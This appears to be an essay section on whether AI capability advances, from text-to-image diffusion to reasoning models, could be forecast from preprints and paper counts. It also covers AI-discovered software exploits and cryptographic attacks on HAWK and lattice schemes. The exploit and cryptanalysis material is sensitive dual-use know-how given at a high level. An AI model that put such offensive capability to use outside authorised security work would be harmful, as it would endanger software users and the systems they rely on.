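OpenAI showed DALL-E 2 on 6 April 2022, and Stable Diffusion, which grew out of the latent diffusion paper, became free to download on 22 August. About three and a half months before DALL-E 2 and eight months before Stable Diffusion, a careful reader of the December 2021 papers could have said that good pictures from text were close and that ordinary users might soon make them on their own computers. Khanbayov and Kurban found practically no diffusion papers at the main AI conferences before 2021, and anyone relying on their counts could have given a warning only after the products were out.

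### GPT-3 and examples in the prompt

GPT-3 could pick up a task from a few examples in its prompt, with no further training. OpenAI posted the paper describing the model on 28 May 2020 and opened a limited test of it two weeks later.

A precursor to this ability was visible in February 2019, when the GPT-2 paper described giving the model pairs of English and French sentences so that it would infer that it should translate. Its French-to-English translations scored 11.5 on BLEU, a 0-to-100 measure of overlap with human translations. This score was poor, and the experiment was easy to see as a curiosity. OpenAI also published the paper on its own website rather than on arXiv.

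In January 2020, *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, by Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI, reported that loss falls smoothly as models grow, roughly in proportion to N^(−0.076), where N is the number of parameters. GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters, about 117 times as many as GPT-2, so a reader could have worked out that its loss would be about 30% lower if the data and computing power kept pace. But the reader could not have used the formula to predict that GPT-3, given a few dozen examples, would score 39.2 BLEU when translating French to English.

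A careful reader could have predicted, 15 months ahead, that a larger GPT-2 would be better at tasks described in its prompt, but could only have guessed how much better. Many researchers at the time expected such tasks to keep requiring a specially trained model.

Counting papers would have helped even less, partly because the vocabulary changed. At ACL, a leading conference on language processing, Khanbayov and Kurban found that "pre-trained language models" peaked as a topic in 2021 and then gave way to "large language models", which appeared in 5 papers in 2022 and 447 in 2025. Someone tracking the older term could have concluded that interest in these models was falling. "Scaling laws" appeared in only 10 papers across all five conferences in 2023. The signature classifies it as a topic about to surge based on the 2025 count, which came five years after the paper that made GPT-3 seem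 worth building.

### Better answers from existing models

Jason Wei and colleagues at Google posted *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* on 28 January 2022. They put eight worked examples in the prompt, each with its intermediate steps written out, and the model imitated them. In the paper's final version, this raised the score of Google's PaLM model on school mathematics problems from 18% to 57% without changing the model. In May 2022 Takeshi Kojima and colleagues found that just adding "Let's think step by step" raised the score of a version of GPT-3 on the same problems from 10% to 41%.

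The advance mainly required a large model and people willing to experiment with it. By July 2020, GPT-3 users had found that the model did arithmetic better when they led it through the steps in a dialogue, and they discussed this on forums and social media. In November 2021, other Google researchers posted a paper on training models to write intermediate results on a "scratchpad". A reader who had seen both could have suggested trying worked steps on harder problems and tested the idea within hours.

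A preprint monitor gets no lead time in a case like this. The paper describes something that people with access to a suitable model can already do, so the ability becomes public on the day of posting or before. Wei and Kojima tested later versions of GPT-3, so it is hard to say how much of this ability the 2020 version had. But the case shows that a safety test of a finished model can become outdated without any further training. According to Khanbayov and Kurban, "chain-of-thought" was among the keywords that surged in 2025, three years later.

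### Reasoning models, which some readers saw coming

OpenAI released o1-preview on 12 September 2024. The model wrote out a long chain of reasoning before answering, which OpenAI had used reinforcement learning to improve. OpenAI's earlier model GPT-4o solved 12% of the problems on a hard American mathematics competition, while the full version of o1, released that December, solved 74%.

Several of the likely ingredients had been public for some time. In March 2022 Eric Zelikman and colleagues posted *STaR*, in which a model writes out its reasoning, keeps the attempts that end in the right answer and trains on them. In May 2023 OpenAI's *Let's Verify Step by Step* described a second model that judged each step of a solution. Choosing among many attempts with its help solved 78% of a sample of competition problems. And in February 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek posted *DeepSeekMath*, which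 introduced a cheap form of reinforcement learning. The model makes several attempts at a problem, and each attempt gets the score

(its reward − the group's average reward) / the group's standard deviation

If the reward is 1 for success and 0 for failure, and one attempt in four is correct, that attempt scores about +1.7 and the others about −0.6. Training then makes reasoning like that in the successful attempt more likely.

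DeepSeek applied this method to a much larger model to produce DeepSeek-R1, which it released with a full report on 20 January 2025. In one experiment, reinforcement learning alone raised the model's score on the mathematics competition from 15.6% to 71%. The training recipe therefore became public about four months after o1-preview had shown what such training could do.

Some readers foresaw the broad direction of OpenAI's o1-preview from published work. In November 2023, almost ten months before its release, Reuters reported that OpenAI had an internal project called Q*. The researcher Nathan Lambert then suggested that OpenAI might be searching over possible chains of reasoning, scoring the individual steps and training on the results. It is less certain that he was right about the details. OpenAI has not published its method, and DeepSeek wrote that it had tried both step scoring and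 a form of tree search and could not get either to work well at scale.

Lambert had read the right papers, but he knew which ones to connect only because of a leak. His guess can't be scored as a forecast because he gave no date or probability. The published results also looked less impressive at the time than they do now. *DeepSeekMath* reported that reinforcement learning raised the score on a collection of competition problems from 46.8% to 51.7%, a gain unlikely to have alarmed anyone.

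In August 2021, Daniel Kokotajlo looked further ahead in a scenario called *What 2026 Looks Like*. He imagined people building larger systems out of many calls to a language model, and his organisation now credits the scenario with anticipating chain-of-thought reasoning and heavy use of computing power after training. He also placed expert-level AI play at the board game Diplomacy in 2025, but Meta's Cicero was already beating most human players in 2022. People remember the claims that came true out of the dozens in a scenario like this.

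The conference counts came too late to warn of o1-preview. The number of papers with the keyword "reasoning" rose from 47 in 2024 to 216 in 2025, but submissions to all five 2024 conferences closed before o1-preview came out, and submissions to all five 2025 conferences closed after. The conferences also grew, but the share of their papers with this keyword still more than tripled, from 0.33% to 1.09%. Much of this rise was probably a response to o1-preview and DeepSeek-R1.

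Research on reinforcement learning, the technique behind the advance, grew every year from 2017 to 2025, with no such jump or clear turning point. Khanbayov and Kurban suggest that research on language models caused the faster growth of the last two years. If so, that growth was also a result of the advance.

### Claude Mythos Preview and hacking

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and gave access only to selected organisations so that they could fix their software first. Anthropic reported that the model had found previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser, including a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD. In a test of turning known Firefox flaws into working attacks, the earlier Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded twice in several hundred attempts, and Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times.

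Most of the flaws were still unpatched, so outsiders could not check them. But the UK's AI Security Institute separately tested the model on a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. It was the first model to complete the whole attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts.

Anthropic said that it had not trained the model specifically for this, and that the skills followed from general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy. So there is no preprint of the combination to find, and perhaps no single combination. Khanbayov and Kurban's detector does rather well here. On the 2025 counts, which were complete before April 2026, it flags "agents", which grew 8.3 times in a year, and "llm agents", which grew 11 times. But the same list had 126 topics, and a flag on "agents" doesn't show that browsers need patching.

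In April 2024 Richard Fang and colleagues reported that an agent built on GPT-4 could exploit 87% of 15 known security flaws when given their published descriptions, but only 7% without them. The other models they tested exploited none. A careful reader could have concluded that finding flaws was now harder than exploiting them, and that a better model might be able to find them. In February 2026 Anthropic reported that Opus 4.6 had found more than 500 serious flaws in open-source software. Shortly before the release of Mythos Preview, Nicholas Carlini, a security researcher at Anthropic, warned in a talk that models could now find and exploit unknown flaws in important software, which they could not do three or four months earlier.

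Many people therefore expected AI to become good at hacking. The jump from 2 successes to 181 within about two months of releases was much harder to foresee, and it determined how long defenders had to prepare.

### Attacks on new kinds of encryption

Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude*, published on 28 July 2026, reports that Claude models found an improved attack on HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme designed to withstand quantum computers. HAWK's security relies on the difficulty of finding a hidden transformation between two lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions.

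Part of the attack on HAWK came from an earlier paper. According to QNu Labs, a security company, academics had proved that an extra symmetry in the lattice would allow a faster attack, but had not established whether HAWK's lattice had one. The Hacker News (2026) links this proof to a paper by Daniël van Gent and Ludo Pulles. Mythos Preview found such a symmetry. For the smallest version of HAWK, which exists only for researchers to attack, this reduced the expected number of operations needed to recover the key from 2⁶⁴ to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million. Larger versions remain impractical to attack.

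Of these cases, this one comes closest to a combination that someone could have found by reading the earlier papers. A careful reader could have seen that the missing step was to find out whether HAWK had the symmetry. But answering that question took new mathematics, and nobody could have known in advance that the answer was yes. A detector based on paper counts would also have had almost no relevant papers to work with.

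Anthropic said Mythos Preview had largely done the research itself, while people chose the project, supplied the computing power and checked the results. In a second project, the model improved an attack on a weakened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type. Coin Insider's *Top Cryptographers Form Review Group as AI Fuels Security Debate* reports that Claude took about a week to do this, while two researchers needed nearly a month to become confident that the method was correct. The independent blog post *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) considers the two results very different in quality, so counting them is a poor way to judge the model's ability.

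*Notes on the Anthropic cryptographic blogpost* (2026), posted on LessWrong the next day, says its author expects models to "continue getting substantially better at this". The author, who was not a cryptographer, gave no date for the improvement, which took four months.

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic published four papers on lattices. In a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *US Tech Giants Back Government Push For Quantum-Safe Security* (2026), Anthropic said that unreleased Claude models were used to find the results. The main result is a quantum algorithm for some of the problems behind ML-KEM and ML-DSA, two standards for encryption and signatures meant to resist attacks by quantum computers. The algorithm beats earlier methods only for keys far larger than anyone uses.

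Root.cz's *Claude objavil teoretický kvantový útok na mriežkové problémy* describes the running time as quasi-polynomial under certain assumptions about scaling. Such an attack can be faster in theory but slower in practice. In an invented example, the old attack takes 2ⁿ steps for a problem of size n, and the new one takes 2 to the power of 20 × (log₂ n)². At n = 1,024, the new attack needs 2²⁰⁰⁰ steps, far more than the old attack's 2¹⁰²⁴. At n of about a million, the old attack needs about 2 to the power of a million steps, and the new one needs only about 2⁸⁰⁰⁰.

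The Cryptography Incident Review Group, a panel of 21 independent researchers, estimated that using the method against the real standards would take more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations. NPR's *Anthropic has found a theoretical way to crack advanced encryption* (2026) quotes an independent reviewer saying that "as a theoretical matter this does come as a surprise".

These statements are enough to include the case, though they give less detail about the division of labour than Anthropic did in July. MeriTalk's *Anthropic Research Reinforces Case for Post-Quantum Migration* attributes the findings to an internal Claude research model. Anthropic also published computer-checked proofs of the main claims, which are good evidence that the mathematics is right but don't show how much of it people contributed.

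Related preprints had appeared that autumn. *Cyclotomic Cosets* (2026), from September, gives quasi-polynomial quantum algorithms for neighbouring problems. It explains that the algorithms do not break learning with errors (LWE), the basic problem in this area, because they need more samples than the known conversion from LWE can supply. *A Quasipolynomial Quantum Algorithm for the Vector Dihedral Coset Problem* (2026), from November, describes the same obstacle and what it would take to remove it. *Beyond LWE* (2026), from October, examines which cryptographic assumptions would survive if one of these neighbouring problems were broken.

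Someone who followed this small literature could have said in October that the theory was advancing and that the number of samples was the gap to watch. The resemblance does not prove that Anthropic's algorithm used the same approach, but it suggests that specialists were better placed than any detector to give early warning, because a few preprints are too small a topic for a detector to pick up.

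The November preprint also shows that a result can take about four months after its discovery to reach the archive, even when no company is keeping it secret. Its author discloses that ChatGPT-5.6 Sol found the main result in a conversation in July 2026. The author then checked and simplified it with the help of several models, and one improvement came from a conversation with a newer model on 26 September.

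Personal contacts gave the earliest warning of the Anthropic papers. Coin Insider's *Anthropic's AI-Discovered Quantum Attack Poses No Immediate Threat to Current Encryption* reports that Anthropic showed its findings to several cryptographers on 16 November. According to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic's AI finds a theoretical way to attack quantum-resistant encryption* (2026), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote three days before publication that a major theoretical breakthrough was coming but would not endanger systems in use. Two days later an Anthropic engineer posted a link to the review group's website, and speculation grew quickly. Some experts told CNN that the lack of information had caused needless panic.

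A joint statement from three US agencies on 2 December is too vague to count as a separate case. The Paypers' *ONCD, NSA, and CISA flag SI risks to cryptography* (2026) reports that the agencies mentioned discoveries affecting "some cryptography currently in use" but did not say which cryptography, and that they saw no immediate and widespread threat. The discoveries could be those in the lattice papers or something else. thezvi postponed his full account until the situation was clearer.

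Chris Peikert, a member of the review group, had argued ten days before the papers came out that laboratories should also publish failed attacks. This would help forecasters as much as cryptographers, because it would show whether Claude's two published successes came from three attempted schemes or three hundred.

### Two popular techniques that led to little

In October 2017 Sara Sabour, Nicholas Frosst and Geoffrey Hinton posted *Dynamic Routing Between Capsules*. Capsule networks group artificial neurons so that each group represents an object's position and orientation as well as its presence. The design seemed likely to fix a weakness of ordinary image recognition, and Hinton was one of the field's most respected researchers. The network recognized handwritten digits extremely well, including overlapping ones. Thousands of later papers cited the work, but capsules never became part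 of the leading image or language systems.

Someone judging by the number of papers and the fame of their authors would probably have ranked capsule networks in 2017 above diffusion models in 2015. But a reader in late 2017 also had reason to doubt capsule networks. Their error rate was 10.6% on CIFAR-10, an image dataset on which diffusion models later did well, while the best conventional networks had an error rate of about 3%. *Machine Learning Systems are Stuck in a Rut* (Barham and Isard, 2019) later explained that capsule networks also ran inefficiently on existing chips and software. They might have fared differently with better hardware support.

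Federated learning trains a shared model on many devices without collecting their data in one place. Google researchers posted the main paper in February 2016, and by April 2017 Google was testing the method in its phone keyboard. Thousands of papers followed. The technique works, and companies use it mostly to protect privacy. It counts as a failure in this comparison only because it has given AI systems few new capabilities, and no leading language model is known to depend on it.

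Contrastive learning, which trains a model to place matching items close together and others far apart, showed a similar pattern in paper counts but had a very different outcome. Khanbayov and Kurban list it among their detector's false alarms because by 2025 it had reached only 2.1 times its 2022 count. But CLIP used contrastive learning to match pictures with captions, and both DALL-E 2 and Stable Diffusion used CLIP. A topic's paper count can stop growing because the technique has failed or because it has been widely adopted.

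| Case | Ingredients public | Combination posted | Capability public | Paper counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pictures from text by diffusion | June 2020 and January 2021 | December 2021 | April 2022 | 128 papers in 2022 |
| GPT-3 | February 2019 and January 2020 | May 2020 | June 2020 | Surge from 2023 |
| Step-by-step prompting | June 2020 | January 2022 | July 2020, in users' experiments | Surge in 2025 |
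| Reasoning models | March 2022 to February 2024 | January 2025 | September 2024 | Surge in 2025 |
| Mythos Preview's hacking | April 2024 | Never | April 2026 | "Agents" surged in 2025 |
| Attack on HAWK | Before 2026 | July 2026 | July 2026 | Too few to count |
| Capsule networks | October 2017 | October 2017 | None of note | Many papers |
| Federated learning | February 2016 | February 2016 | April 2017, in keyboards | Many papers |

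Diffusion was the only one of the six advances in the table for which a paper described the combination more than a few weeks before the capability appeared. The ingredients were usually public a year or more ahead, but so were the ingredients of many combinations that led to no advance. Of the three ways to miss a combination described earlier, misjudging its effect was the most common here. People knew that models could translate a little, work in steps and attack known flaws, but underestimated how much better the next version would be.

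### Would anyone have heard an alarm?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017) that there will be no agreed signal that general AI is near. He began with a 1968 experiment by the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley, who let smoke drift into a room where students were filling in forms. Among students who were alone, 75% reported the smoke, compared with 10% of those in a room with two actors who ignored it.

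Yudkowsky's explanation is that people look calm while checking whether others are worried, and so reassure one another. He argues that people learn from a fire alarm that they can leave without embarrassment, more than they learn that there is a fire. He thinks general AI will have no such alarm, because no particular result will make it socially safe to worry while there is still time.

He also gave reasons why experts would not provide the signal. Few of them know about the best unpublished work. Most judge how far off an advance is by how hard it would be with current tools, which will have changed by the time someone achieves it. He recalled that the physicist Enrico Fermi put the chance of a chain reaction in uranium at about 10% three years before supervising the first one.

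Katja Grace, who founded the research group AI Impacts, replied to Yudkowsky in *Beyond Fire Alarms* (2021). She doubted that fear of embarrassment explains as much as he supposed, and noted that people often act on ambiguous signs of danger without any alarm. Weaker signals, such as a public demonstration or a report from respected people, can make concern somewhat more acceptable without settling the question. People who want more caution can therefore work on improving evidence and discussion instead of waiting for one decisive event.

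The cases mostly support Yudkowsky's view of what experts notice. No paper in them led the field to agree that a large advance was coming. *DeepSeekMath* described the method that DeepSeek later used for R1, but reported a gain of only five points. The people who knew most about o1-preview and Mythos Preview worked for the companies that developed them, and everyone else learned from the announcements. The surge of papers that might have served as a warning came after the products were released.

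These cases give more support to Grace on what people do. In 2019 OpenAI delayed the release of the full GPT-2 for nine months because it feared misuse, although many researchers thought the fear was exaggerated. HAWK's developers withdrew it from the US standards process the day after Anthropic published, because of an attack that threatened no system in use. The US standards institute began looking for replacements for today's encryption in 2016, when no quantum computer came close to breaking it.

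The lattice papers led to a response within days. By 3 December, the US government and eight large technology companies were urging everyone to move to the new standards sooner, although the papers had slightly lowered confidence in the mathematics behind two of those standards. The government and companies could act on this ambiguous signal because officials had already agreed on the precaution. MeriTalk reports that US agencies already had until the end of 2030 to switch the key exchange in their most important systems.

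Yudkowsky's claim is about general AI, and these capabilities are narrower, so none of this refutes him. Cryptographers also have unusual advantages, since they can often state exactly what a break would mean and have a replacement ready. People who worry about general AI don't agree on what would count as a sign or on what to do when they see one. Grace's reply is most convincing where someone has settled both questions beforehand.
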